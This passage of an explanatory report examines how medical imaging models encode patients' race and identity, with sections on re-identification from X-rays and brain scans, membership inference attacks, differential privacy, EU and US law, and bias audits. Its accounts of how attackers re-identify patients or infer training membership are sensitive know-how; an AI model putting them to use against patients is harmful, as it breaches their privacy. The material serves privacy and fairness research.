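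A developer can strengthen any of these claims by planting shortcuts. The developer adds a marker to some of the training images, trains a copy of the model on them and checks whether the test detects the marker. Suppose the test detects a marker that agrees with the diagnosis 90 percent of the time but misses one that agrees 60 percent of the time. A clean result on the real model is then some evidence against strong shortcuts of that kind, but none against weak ones. The developer should also plant diffuse shortcuts, such as a slight change in contrast across the whole image, because a test that detects a marker in the corner may miss them.

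## What data minimisation assumes about images

A hospital can try to keep a model from learning unintended patient attributes by giving it less data to learn from, rather than searching for those attributes after training. European law requires this to some extent. Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines data minimisation only as the requirement that personal data be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of the processing (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016).

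The same article bars organisations from using data collected for one purpose for an incompatible one (purpose limitation), and from keeping identifiable data longer than the purpose requires (storage limitation). Both rules are looser for scientific research. Reusing data for research does not count as an incompatible purpose, and researchers may keep identifiable data longer if they protect the data.

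The word "adequate" means that an organisation can also hold too little data. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, tells organisations to identify the minimum data their purpose needs and hold no more, but its guidance also covers data that are inadequate for the purpose.

US law relies more on de-identification. The privacy rule under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, has a "minimum necessary" standard, but the standard does not cover disclosures to clinicians for treatment, and it stops applying once a hospital has de-identified its data. The hospital can do that by removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates, ages over 89, full-face photographs and biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, provided it does not know that the remaining data could identify someone. Alternatively, a qualified expert can conclude that the risk of identification is very small.

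Race, sex and type of insurance are not among the 18 identifiers that must be removed under HIPAA's Safe Harbor method, so an American hospital can publish them alongside its X-rays. That is probably one reason most of the evidence on race comes from American collections.

Hospitals usually apply data minimisation rules field by field. This works for a spreadsheet, where deleting the race column removes the recorded race. For images, it depends on assumptions about what information a model lacks, what the file's metadata contain and what an image shows.

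### "The model was never given the patient's race"

A model can encode patients' race even when race is left out of the training labels, though its developer may assume otherwise. Glocker's probes could predict race from a disease network trained only on White patients. Networks can also predict insurance type from normal chest X-rays, which few people drafting a privacy policy would expect.

Once the race field is deleted, a patient's race has to be estimated from the image. In a collection with as few Black patients as Stanford's, even an accurate model would be wrong about more than half of the patients it flagged as Black. Deletion therefore gives some protection against someone trying to find out one patient's race. It gives very little protection against a model that gives lower scores to a whole group on average, because the model can do that without being right about each member.

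### "We removed the metadata"

A medical image file has a header that lists details such as the patient's name and date of birth and the scanner used. Hospitals remove or replace the identifying entries before sharing images, but some identifiers are in the picture itself. In 2017, Google cancelled the release of 100,000 chest X-rays two days before publication, after the NIH warned that they still contained personal information. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022) recount this in *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, a study of the NIH collection that was released. That collection has numbers in place of names and black boxes over personal details in the images.

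The researchers trained a network to judge whether two X-rays show the same person. The network processes each X-ray in the same way, then compares the results. On 100,000 new pairs, half of them same-patient pairs, the AUROC was 0.994. A version of the network still recognised 86 percent of same-patient pairs taken twelve years apart. New diseases and different camera positions made little difference. On CheXpert images, without retraining, the AUROC was 0.987, so the network was not relying only on traces of how the NIH had processed its files.

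The network would be less useful to an attacker than its AUROC of 0.994 suggests, because it wrongly matched 1.8 percent of pairs from different patients. Comparing one X-ray with all 112,120 in the collection would therefore produce about 2,000 false matches.

Ranking X-rays by similarity works better. Packhäuser and colleagues trained a second network to produce embeddings and used them to find the closest match to each X-ray in a test set of 25,596. The closest match came from the same patient 99.6 percent of the time, so nearly every X-ray must have had another from the same patient in the set. An attacker usually wouldn't know whether the set included the target, and the test does not measure how similar the closest X-ray from a different patient would look.

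The attacker also needs an X-ray of a known person, for instance from a stolen CD. A match then links that person to the information in the public collection, such as diagnoses. *Patient Re-Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning in Trunk Computed Tomography Images* (Ueda, Ogawa and Ishida, 2024) proposes the same technique for a benign purpose, reconnecting CT scans with metadata that a hospital has lost or wrongly assigned. If software can do this, a scan can still identify the patient after its metadata is removed.

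Brain scans are a harder case, because an MRI of the head also records the face. Hospitals can blur or cut away the face before sharing a scan. But Bajar and colleagues cite their earlier finding that software still used features of the brain to match 66 to 73 percent of such scans to the right person.

An October 2026 study tested whether sharing embeddings is safer than sharing scans. It checked whether each embedding's nearest neighbour in the same collection came from the same person.

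| Source of the numbers | OASIS-2 (150 people) | MIRIAD (69 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AnatCL | 92% | 99.7% |
| DINO-ViT | 82% | 98.7% |
| 3D-Neuro-SimCLR | 66% | 97.9% |
| Brain-MRI-SSL | 58% | 98.2% |
| SAM-Med3D | 14% | 89.6% |
| 15 anatomical measurements | 75% | 99.9% |
| Guessing | 0.7% | 1.4% |

None of the five models was trained to recognise individuals, but they could still do so. The row for anatomical measurements suggests why. Brains differ so much that 15 ordinary measurements are enough to pick most people out of a small group, so a model that preserves anatomy will also preserve identity.

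These percentages would probably be lower in a real attack, because a hospital has far more than 150 patients. Bajar and colleagues describe an attacker who links scans from one clinic to embeddings released by another, but they matched scans only within each collection. Their probes for sex mostly failed to transfer between the two collections.

MIRIAD is an especially easy test because some people had twelve scans over nine visits, so at least some pairs of scans came from the same visit. Bajar's team cites critics who argued that near-identical images explained the results of an earlier re-identification study. That objection applies less to the OASIS-2 figures because the dataset's follow-ups extend over years.

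Re-identifying patients and inferring their attributes are also separate risks. SAM-Med3D's embeddings were the hardest to link to a person, but sex was easier to predict from them than from most other models' embeddings. AnatCL's embeddings were the easiest to link and the worst for predicting sex. A hospital that tested for only one of these risks when choosing a model could easily increase the other.

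### "An X-ray shows only what the doctor needs"

A chest X-ray ordered to look for pneumonia also records the patient's bones, heart, fat and build. A retinal photograph taken to check for diabetic eye disease contains information about sex, age and smoking. In principle, a hospital could minimise an image by cropping it or lowering its resolution until only the relevant information remained.

The experiments suggest that this rarely works. When X-rays were only 224 pixels wide, the size Zech and colleagues used to detect pneumonia, the closest match found by Packhäuser's model was still the right patient 97.6 percent of the time, although the rest of the ranked list got much worse. Gichoya's networks still predicted race fairly well at 32 pixels, which is too coarse for most diagnoses. In the Boston data, cropping to the lungs did not reduce the race information that Sutariya and Petersen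 could read from their network's embeddings. Removing image detail generally makes diagnosis fail before it prevents the prediction of identity or race.

The same pixels serve several purposes. The outline of the heart helps to diagnose an enlarged heart and to recognise the patient. The GDPR limits data to what is necessary, and diagnosis requires the outline, so a hospital can comply fully and still hold an image that identifies the patient.

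### What remains in a trained model

A hospital that trains a model and then deletes the images may still hold patient data in the model. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, the body of the EU's privacy regulators, concluded that a trained model is not automatically anonymous. For the model to count as anonymous, the developer has to show that the likelihood of extracting personal data about the training patients, through an attack or ordinary queries, is insignificant.

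A membership inference attack tests whether a patient's record was in the training data. Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* explains that models usually make more confident predictions about records they were trained on, so the attacker compares the target model's prediction with those of models trained without the record.

Askari and Golnari, following the same approach, measured the risk for each record as

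*θ* = Φ((*μ*(in) − *μ*(out)) / √(*σ*²(in) + *σ*²(out))),

where *μ* and *σ*² are the average and variance of the score that models give the record, either with it in their training data or without it. If the averages are 2.0 and 1.0 and both standard deviations are 0.5, *θ* is 0.92. It can be read as an AUROC.

Earlier studies averaged this risk over all patients and found little to worry about, but an average can hide a high risk to a few patients. If 99 percent of patients have a risk of 0.5 and the other 1 percent have a risk of 1.0, the average is 0.505.

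In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (*Nature*, 2026), Moritz Knolle's team at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) attacked models built on seven medical datasets, including one of 377,110 chest X-rays, and examined the results for each patient. The attacks failed for a large share of the data but linked some patients to a model with almost 100 percent certainty, according to TUM's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026). Askari and Golnari found the same unevenness on a smaller scale. Even with linear classifiers on RAD-DINO embeddings, the attack's AUROC exceeded 0.9 for 1.4 percent of patients, about 150 people.

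Learning that someone's record was in a model's training data matters most when the data comes from a specific group of patients. Knowing that someone's X-ray was in a general hospital collection reveals little, but knowing that someone's blood test helped train a model for cancer treatment suggests that the person had cancer. To learn this, an attacker needs access to the model, a copy of the record and enough similar data to train comparison models. These requirements rule out casual snooping but not a well-equipped criminal or data broker.

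Patients from under-represented groups appeared more often among the 1 percent at greatest risk, though Askari and Golnari note that group size partly explains this. Removing race from what a model encodes would not solve this problem, because the model's encoding of race does not predict patients' exposure.

The best-established defence is differential privacy. A training method *M* satisfies it if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one patient and any set *S* of possible models,

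P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^*ε* P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*) + *δ*.

When *ε* and *δ* are small, training would have been almost as likely to produce the same model without a given patient's data. Developers usually achieve this by capping each record's influence on the weights and adding random noise during training. With *ε* = 1 and *δ* = 0, an attacker who starts out 50 percent sure that a patient was included can become at most 73 percent sure.

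Knolle's team thinks differential privacy can preserve diagnostic accuracy, while Packhäuser and colleagues warn that it makes models worse. Both can be true, because the loss in performance depends on the privacy budget, *ε*, and the amount of data. *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* calls the choice of budget a matter of policy and adds that zero risk is possible only when no information is present.

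A model trained with differential privacy could still learn to predict a new patient's race from an X-ray. Differential privacy hides whether any one patient's data was used in training, but the link between X-rays and race is a pattern across thousands of patients.

De-identification can harm the patients it is supposed to protect. In *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) trained 200 models, each on the older records of a random half of a group of patients, then tested them on the same patients' later records. Training on a patient's older records shifted a model's predictions towards that patient's earlier state of health. The shift was small on average but exceeded 70 percentage points in some cases, and on heart tracings it was detectable more than 25 years later.

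When patients returned with a new condition, models trained on their earlier records were less likely to detect it. A clinic could avoid this by not using the model on those patients, but de-identification makes it hard to know which patients were in the training data. Germany's breast screening programme, for example, uses a model trained on 1.2 million mammograms from the same population it now screens.

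### When a possible inference becomes sensitive data

The GDPR prohibits processing special categories of data unless an exception applies. According to a note in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, these categories include racial or ethnic origin, health, genetic data and biometric data used for unique identification, but not sex or age.

The EU Court of Justice has interpreted the categories of sensitive data broadly. Case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law under which an ethics commission published declarations of private interests online. Some declarations named the person's spouse or partner, from which readers could work out the person's sexual orientation. The Court held that publishing such data counts as processing sensitive data, even though the declarations never mentioned sexual orientation.

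Two later rulings, which are more relevant to models, show that a probable inference can be enough to trigger the prohibition. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court held that the prohibition applies even if the information revealed is incorrect or the company was not trying to obtain it. In the 2024 *Lindenapotheke* case, it treated orders for pharmacy medicines as health data although the customer might have been buying them for someone else.

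If data counted as sensitive whenever it could reveal a sensitive attribute, every chest X-ray would be racial data, because a network can predict race from it. One reason to accept this rule is that protection would mean little if companies could deduce what they may not ask. But the rule would make almost everything sensitive, since names, addresses and shopping lists also reveal ethnicity or health to someone with enough data. The GDPR doesn't go that far for photographs. Recital 51 says they count as biometric data only when someone processes them by technical means that allow unique identification.

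A sensible place to draw the line is between being able to infer something and actually inferring it. An X-ray in an archive, or a pneumonia model whose embeddings encode race, only makes the inference possible. The inference is made when a program outputs "Black, 91 percent" for a named patient, or when a researcher runs a probe on that patient's embedding. A pneumonia score that differs with the patient's race without stating it falls between the two. No European court has ruled on such a score, and nobody could tell from a single score whether race had affected it.

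A hospital's medical images are already health data, so the stricter rules apply whether or not they reveal race. But inferring race from an image uses it for a new purpose. A patient who consents to a scan to diagnose pneumonia has not agreed to racial classification, and a hospital that adds it needs a separate legal justification.

The EU's AI Act also defines biometric categorisation systems by their purpose, which is "assigning natural persons to specific categories" from their biometric data, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 5(1)(g) bans such systems if they categorise individuals to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The Act defines biometric data as the result of technical processing of physical characteristics,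 which arguably covers an embedding of an X-ray.

A company that sold software to infer patients' race from scans would probably violate this ban, but a pneumonia model would not, however strongly it encoded race, because it is not meant to classify people by race. The ban also exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, and the Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so studies like Gichoya's remain legal.

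Much of this law changed in 2026 or may soon change. The position in December 2026 is:

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| GDPR rules on minimisation and special categories | In force, with amendments under negotiation |
| AI Act ban on inferring race from biometric data | Applied since February 2025 |
| AI Act permission to use sensitive data against bias | In force since summer 2026 |
| AI Act duties for high-risk systems | Postponed to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) |

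The Digital Omnibus on AI is in force, but a separate Digital Omnibus that would amend the GDPR is still a proposal. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the Commission wanted the GDPR to apply only to bodies that can actually re-identify a person. Under that rule, a laboratory without reference scans could have argued that its brain embeddings were not personal data, even if another laboratory could match them to patients.

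EU governments rejected that change in the negotiating position they agreed on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they would keep the existing definition of personal data. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

The proposal also contains an exception for "incidental or residual" sensitive data in AI systems, and *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* lists its scope as needing clarification. The Commission's version would have developers remove such data when they find them or, if that takes disproportionate effort, keep them from affecting outputs. That wording suits a stray medical record in a training file but is much less suited to an attribute spread across an embedding, because a non-linear probe may still read the attribute after erasure.

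### Auditing for race requires data on race

Data minimisation can make it harder to check a model for bias. Most of the external datasets in Yang's 2024 study did not record race, which made them more private but meant they could not be used to audit a model for racial gaps.

During the drafting of the AI omnibus, the Commission proposed letting developers and users of all AI systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, according to a document from the Austrian Parliament. The EU's data protection authorities accepted the aim, but their joint opinion of January 2026 recommended that such processing remain limited to cases of strict necessity, with a clear scope and strong safeguards, the National Law Review reports.

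The final law, published on EUR-Lex as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), combines the two positions. The new Article 4a covers all AI systems, as the Commission wanted, but keeps the test of strict necessity and sets six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits re-use and applies strong security, including pseudonyms.
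- It controls and documents access.
- No other party receives or gets access to the data.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

Some of these conditions are poorly suited to auditing. If no other party may have access to the data, an independent auditor will find it hard to check a developer's claims. The requirement to delete the data after correcting bias assumes that the bias stays corrected, but Yang's team found that networks that were fair in Boston were often unfair elsewhere. Each new hospital would therefore have to collect the data again.

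The article permits this processing but does not require it of anyone outside the high-risk rules. Developers of high-risk systems can use the permission now, but their duty to look for bias starts later.

There are also serious arguments against collecting race. A stored record can leak, and a later owner of the data may use it for something the patient never agreed to. An audit needs many patients from small groups, and these groups are over-represented among Knolle's most exposed patients. Supporters of collection reply that a model can treat these patients worse whether or not anyone records their race, and that nobody would find out without the record.

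One apparent compromise is to audit using race labels predicted by a network. In a collection like Stanford's, a race classifier that was right for 91 percent of each group would produce a "Black" group in which only 43 percent of patients were actually Black, and another group that was less than 1 percent Black. If the true gap in miss rates were six percentage points, the audit would show a gap of only about 2.5 points, even if the classifier's mistakes were unrelated to the diagnosis. The method also infers every patient's race to avoid asking some of them.

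A better compromise is to collect race from a sample of patients. Suppose a model misses disease in 25 percent of ill Black patients and 19 percent of ill White patients, as in Glocker's Boston results. An audit would need about 750 ill patients from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that gap at the usual significance level. If 7 percent of patients are Black and 90 percent of patients are ill, the hospital would have to ask roughly 12,000 people, which is still far fewer than the number whose scans trained the model.

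Correcting a gap can require more data than finding it. Retraining with equal weight for each group requires race labels on the training images, and using a separate cut-off for each group requires every future patient's race. "Strictly necessary" should therefore mean something different for each of these steps, but Article 4a does not specify this.

### Limits that still help

Minimisation can't remove race or identity from a useful scan, but it can limit what people do with it. The most practical first step is to restrict access. A hospital can return a diagnosis without releasing the embedding, which prevents an outsider from probing it or using it to match patients. It can also restrict and log queries to the model, which makes membership attacks harder. Simpler classifiers also reduce leakage, as does shorter training, which Askari and Golnari found caused little or no loss of accuracy.

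For latent attributes, limiting the purposes for which images may be used works better than limiting what the images contain. A data-sharing agreement can prohibit predicting race or matching patients, even though the images make both possible. Such a ban is hard to enforce because a recipient can run a probe privately and leave no trace. The GDPR's allowance for research also means that a study of race prediction may well be compatible with the hospital's original reason for taking the scans.

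Lower resolution helps only a little. It may hide small identifying details, and it made Packhäuser's full rankings much less accurate, but a hospital should not describe a 224-pixel X-ray as anonymous.

Retention limits are the only data minimisation limits that protect against inferences nobody has discovered yet. A hospital that stored a retinal photograph in 2010 had no reason to think that software would later infer the patient's sex from it. Deleting the photograph would have removed that risk without anyone having to foresee it. But researchers would have lost an image they could have used to test later models for bias, and the deletion would not have undone what any model had already learned from it.

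## Overseeing capabilities that nobody specified

Data protection law covers a hospital's images and, in many cases, the models built from them. A device regulator must also review any model that a company wants to sell for diagnosis. That review centres on the intended use stated by the manufacturer, and no manufacturer of pneumonia software lists inferring race as an intended use.

### How an unplanned ability gets through review

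Most imaging software reaches the US market through the 510(k) process of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The manufacturer states the intended use, for example flagging suspected collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays so that a radiologist reads them first. The manufacturer must then show that the software is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness. For imaging AI, the main evidence is usually accuracy on a set of test images.

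The process doesn't require the manufacturer to find out what else the model's embeddings contain. If race affects the diagnosis, the effect on overall accuracy may be barely visible. Suppose the software detects 75 percent of collapsed lungs in Black patients and 81 percent in everyone else, and Black patients make up 7 percent of the patients with a collapsed lung in the test set. The overall detection rate is then 80.6 percent. Closing the gap would raise it only to 81 percent, so a reviewer comparing the software with a predicate that detects 80 percent would reach the same decision.

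Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, make the same point about American and European approval, which shows that a product performs appropriately for its intended use but not that it is safe and unbiased for particular groups. Evidence on patient outcomes is rarer still. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025 to a registered prospective trial. Three had been studied for outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Lunde partly attributes this to the reliance on predicates.

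### What the rules require in December 2026

The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices, from January 2025, recommends that manufacturers report performance by sex, age, race and other characteristics. Guidance isn't binding, though reviewers can ask for the data. An FDA agenda puts the final version on its B-list of documents to publish if resources allow. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. A senator has drafted a bill that would give the FDA new powers over AI, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

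A separate US rule prohibits hospitals and other providers that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", a term that includes diagnostic AI. The health department adopted the rule in 2024 under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health care. From May 2025, providers also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use "input variables or factors" measuring race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

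That wording fits a formula that takes race as an input much better than it fits an X-ray network. The network's inputs are pixels, and no single pixel measures race. A hospital that reads the rule literally would leave the network off its list and have no specific duty to examine it, although one could argue that an encoded attribute is a "factor". The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but nobody could enforce it until someone discovered the unequal errors.

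The EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing the problem. It treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs approval from an outside body, as most diagnostic imaging software does. The developer must examine its data for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination, and state the system's performance for specific groups where appropriate. It must also design the system so that a person can oversee it and notice unexpected performance. These duties were postponed and will start to apply to medical devices in 2028. Until then, manufacturers mainly have to meet the EU's device regulation, which requires clinical evidence and monitoring after sale but ties both to the device's intended purpose.

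### Can a radiologist catch the error?

Human oversight is a common safeguard in such rules, and the researchers who showed that networks can predict race from X-rays doubted that it would work. They set out the argument in the 2021 preprint, where Banerjee and colleagues call human oversight "of limited use" for recognising and mitigating the problem. It has four steps:

1. Networks learn to recognise race easily, so many medical models probably can.
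2. A model with that ability could let race affect its diagnoses.
3. Radiologists can't see race in an X-ray, and they usually don't have the patient's race in front of them.
4. A radiologist who checks a diagnosis therefore can't tell that an error depends on race.

The preprint has some evidence for the first step. Probes identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.86 using a network trained to detect disease and 0.83 using one trained to recognise individual patients. The networks may not have learned race from those tasks, but the first step requires only that the information is present in them. The second step is possible, but the evidence on whether it happens is mixed.

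The third step is weaker than it looks. Nobody has published a proper test of whether radiologists can learn to recognise race from X-rays. Even if they can't, the doctor treating the patient can usually recognise it in person, and a hospital could show the patient's race next to the X-ray.

The fourth step fails to distinguish noticing an error from noticing what the errors have in common. A radiologist who reads every X-ray can see that the model missed a pneumonia without knowing the patient's race. Banerjee and colleagues imagine a model that misclassifies all Black patients, and say radiologists "would not be able to tell". Radiologists who read the X-rays themselves would surely notice that the model was failing very often, though they might not notice which patients it was failing on.

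A realistic gap is much harder to notice, and knowing each patient's race would hardly help. In Glocker's Boston data, the miss rates were 25 percent for ill Black patients and 19 percent for ill White patients. If a radiologist sees 20 ill Black patients a month, the model would miss about five, compared with about four if it performed equally well for both groups. Chance alone moves that number up or down by about two from month to month. The preprint's conclusion therefore holds for small gaps, but mainly because one doctor sees too few patients to detect them.

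Human review offers even less protection when the doctor doesn't form an independent opinion. The doctor may trust the software, or the software may clear X-rays that no doctor then reads. Some models also predict things no doctor can check by eye, such as the risk of heart disease from a retinal photograph.

The published 2022 paper leaves out the passage on human oversight but still warns of an "enormous risk". AuntMinnie's *AI for medical imaging must be monitored for bias* quotes two radiologists, Madison Kocher and Christoph Lee, who similarly worry that models could use race "unbeknownst to radiologists, referring providers, and patients alike".

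### Finding the pattern in many patients

Gichoya and colleagues accept that errors too subtle to notice in one patient show up when somebody counts them across thousands. They say regulators do not yet have strong processes for identifying when models unexpectedly recognize patients' race, or for reducing the resulting harms. They recommend auditing models by race, sex and age, and including patients' self-reported race in datasets where possible.

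Many datasets lack the race labels that such an audit needs. RSNA's *Radiologists Share Tips to Prevent AI Bias* describes a survey of 23 public chest X-ray datasets, of which only 17 percent reported race or ethnicity.

The audit also requires the right diagnosis for patients the model classified as healthy. If radiologists read only the X-rays that the model flags, nobody discovers the cases it missed, and its detection rate looks perfect in every group. A hospital can look for missed cases by having radiologists read a random sample of the cleared X-rays without seeing the model's output. That doesn't help if the radiologists also miss more disease in one group, so some patients also need a later scan, a laboratory test or follow-up.

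The number of patients is often the biggest obstacle. In the supplement to their review, Walston and colleagues work through an example with software that detects tuberculosis. To compare two groups of equal size, the number of ill patients needed in each is

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the detection rates in the two groups and *p* is their average. The 1.96 sets the usual 5 percent significance level, and the 0.84 gives the audit an 80 percent chance of finding a real gap.

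Suppose the software detects 95 percent of cases in men and 85 percent in women. Then *n* = (0.832 + 0.351)² / 0.01, or about 140 ill patients of each sex. If one patient in ten has tuberculosis, the audit needs about 1,400 men and 1,400 women. Walston and colleagues describe this as a "half-width" of 5 percent, which is easy to misread, because the gap that the sample can detect is 10 points. Smaller gaps need far more patients:

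| Detection rates | Ill patients per group | All patients per group, if 10% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| 95% and 85% | 140 | 1,400 |
| 92.5% and 87.5% | about 560 | about 5,600 |
| 91% and 89% | about 3,500 | about 35,000 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many patients. When a group makes up only 7 percent of patients, the comparison group is much larger, which slightly reduces the number needed from the small group. About 280 ill patients from the small group would then be enough to detect a five-point gap, but a hospital would have to go through roughly 40,000 patients to find them.

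Few trials are that large. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* describes the MIT Critical Data team's proposal to gather evidence in stages. Manufacturers would report demographics before clearance, run a study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and later run trials of at least 2,000 patients with subgroup analyses planned in advance. This would be a big improvement on current practice, but a trial of 2,000 patients would include just 14 Black patients with the disease if 10 percent of participants had it and 7 percent of those were Black.

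Monitoring after release can gather the cases needed to detect a gap between groups. A hospital that runs the software on 40,000 people a year could detect the five-point gap in about a year if it records race and checks enough diagnoses. Smaller hospitals would have to combine their data, but they should compare groups within each hospital, because pooling can distort the gaps. Reports of individual accidents are a poor substitute for monitoring because each missed case looks like an ordinary error and doesn't reveal the unequal rate.

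### What manufacturers and researchers report now

Walston and colleagues measured gaps in the published evidence by checking whether 545 studies reported results by sex, age, or race and ethnicity. The studies tested 252 commercial radiology products on outside patients.

Most of the studies (392) gave the number of patients in at least one set of groups, but only 83 gave the software's performance by group. The 77 studies that gave both make up 14 percent of the total and cover 52 of the 252 products. Race was the least reported attribute. Only 45 studies gave a racial or ethnic breakdown, and eight gave both the number of patients and the performance for each racial or ethnic group.

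The review shows that software can have a high overall detection rate and still miss many cases in one group. If a group makes up a share *x* of the ill patients and the overall detection rate is *S*, the group's rate could be as low as 1 − (1 − *S*)/*x*, which happens when every missed patient belongs to that group. Black patients typically made up 9.8 percent of the patients in studies that reported race. At that share of the ill patients, software that detects 95 percent of cases overall could detect only 49 percent in Black patients. This is the mathematical worst case, not an estimate for any product, but the published results of most products can't rule it out.

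Walston and colleagues also applied their sample-size formula to 21 tuberculosis datasets and found 14 probably too small to compare men and women. One had 1,232 patients, of whom 139 had tuberculosis according to the paper and 132 according to the supplement. Either way, the whole dataset had fewer cases than the formula requires for one sex.

The review found no evidence that newer studies or manufacturer-funded studies were more likely to report results by group. Reporting may still have improved over time, because the odds could have changed by anything from a 4 percent fall to a 13 percent rise per year, and a 13 percent annual rise would more than triple the odds in a decade. One author searched for and selected the studies, and the search ended in November 2024. Manufacturers may also have given regulators analyses that they never published.

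*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found that regulatory documents in Japan also did not report performance by age, sex or ethnicity for any approved product it examined. The documents for three products did report differences between makes of scanner. One program for finding lung nodules detected 65 percent of them on GE machines and 69 percent on Canon ones. Manufacturers can evidently report results by subgroup when they consider the subgroup relevant.

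Walston and colleagues describe a circular problem in which regulators lack the data to write rules, and manufacturers publish little because no rule requires it. They don't think it is practical to demand more data from patients, who may decline to give it. They suggest that a hospital without demographic records also test the software on a benchmark dataset that includes them. This would reveal some gaps in performance between groups, but it can't replace a local check because software that is fair at one hospital is often not fair at another.

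### Four ways to regulate

Proposals for dealing with unplanned abilities differ in what they would catch:

| Proposal | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Audit outcomes by group | Unequal errors, whatever the cause | Groups nobody recorded, and gaps too small for the sample |
| Test for listed attributes before approval | Attributes that are easy to read from the model | Attributes not on the list, and whether diagnoses depend on the listed ones |
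| Restrict what embeddings may be used for | Deliberate inference of race or identity | Any effect of race on the diagnosis itself |
| Accept encoding and regulate use | Discriminatory decisions | Use of an attribute that nobody can prove |

Testing for listed attributes is the quickest option, since a probe takes little time to train, but choosing a pass mark is difficult. A probe can predict race with an AUROC of around 0.7 even from a network with random weights, so every model would fail a ban on encoding race. A limit on strong encoding would push developers towards erasing the attribute, which can make diagnosis worse and still leave information that a non-linear classifier can read. It makes more sense to require developers to publish the probe's scores for both the trained model and an untrained network, and to treat a large difference as a reason for a closer audit.

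Restricting embeddings can stop a company from buying them to sort patients by race, but it would not change the diagnoses of the pneumonia model that produces them.

The case for regulating use is that the ability isn't harmful by itself, as Gichoya and colleagues state, and that developers can't reliably remove it. But a regulator would struggle to prove that race changed a diagnosis, as the disagreements among researchers show. In practice, the regulator would have to rely on unequal results, so this proposal depends on the first one.

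Oversight should therefore rely mainly on audits by group. They work even if nobody understands the mechanism, and they also catch gaps caused by bad labels or a badly chosen cut-off, which harm patients just as much. However, somebody has to pay for them. Parkar, Offiah and colleagues (2025) say in *Inequity in imaging*, a statement from a subcommittee of the European Society of Radiology, that radiologists must actively check for bias in the AI they use. A single department could find a very large gap that way, but most departments cannot reach the sample sizes given above. Manufacturers sell the same software to many hospitals, so they are better placed to organise the audits, provided an outsider can check the results.

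### When the unplanned ability is useful

An ability that nobody specified can also help patients. Suppose a clinic photographs the eyes of people with diabetes to check for eye disease, and researchers discover that the clinic's model also encodes whether a patient has anaemia. The clinic already sees these patients and takes the photographs, so looking for anaemia would cost almost nothing, and a doctor could confirm it with a simple blood test.

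The intended-use system can also delay a beneficial use. A manufacturer that wants to report anaemia has to submit the new use for review, even if the model itself hasn't changed. The review is still worthwhile because the model could raise many false alarms. The classifier for low haemoglobin that Lang and colleagues studied had an AUROC of 0.79. If its scores were normally distributed and the cut-off were midway between the groups, it would classify 72 percent of each group correctly. If 2 percent of 10,000 patients had undiagnosed anaemia, it would find about 143 of the 200 cases and raise nearly 2,800 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 20 would be right.

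A stricter cut-off that wrongly flagged 5 percent of healthy patients would reduce the false alarms to 490, but it would find only about 61 cases. That might be acceptable for anaemia, because the follow-up is a blood test. For a suspected cancer, the follow-up could be a CT scan or a biopsy, and screening with the same error rates could do more harm than good.

Radiologists already report things they weren't looking for, such as a lung nodule on a heart scan, and a colleague can confirm the nodule by looking at the image. The argument that software should do the same is weaker, because a score for anaemia or dementia may have nothing visible behind it. Running a program on every patient to search for a condition is also screening rather than accidental discovery, so it needs the kind of evidence that screening programmes usually require.

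Consent also depends on the disease. Most people who agreed to an eye photograph would presumably want to hear about treatable anaemia. Some wouldn't want to know that they have a raised risk of Parkinson's disease, since no treatment stops it from progressing and the result could stay in their records for years. Before taking the photograph, a clinic can ask which kinds of unexpected result the patient wants to hear about. It can't list diseases that no model can detect yet, so it would have to ask about categories, such as treatable and untreatable conditions, and ask again if it wants to reanalyse old photographs.

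### One foundation model, many devices

Intended-use review depends on a device having a stated purpose, but a foundation model has no single purpose. One company may use its embeddings to build a pneumonia detector, and another may use them to build a tool that estimates heart risk. The FDA reviews those finished devices, not the foundation model on its own.

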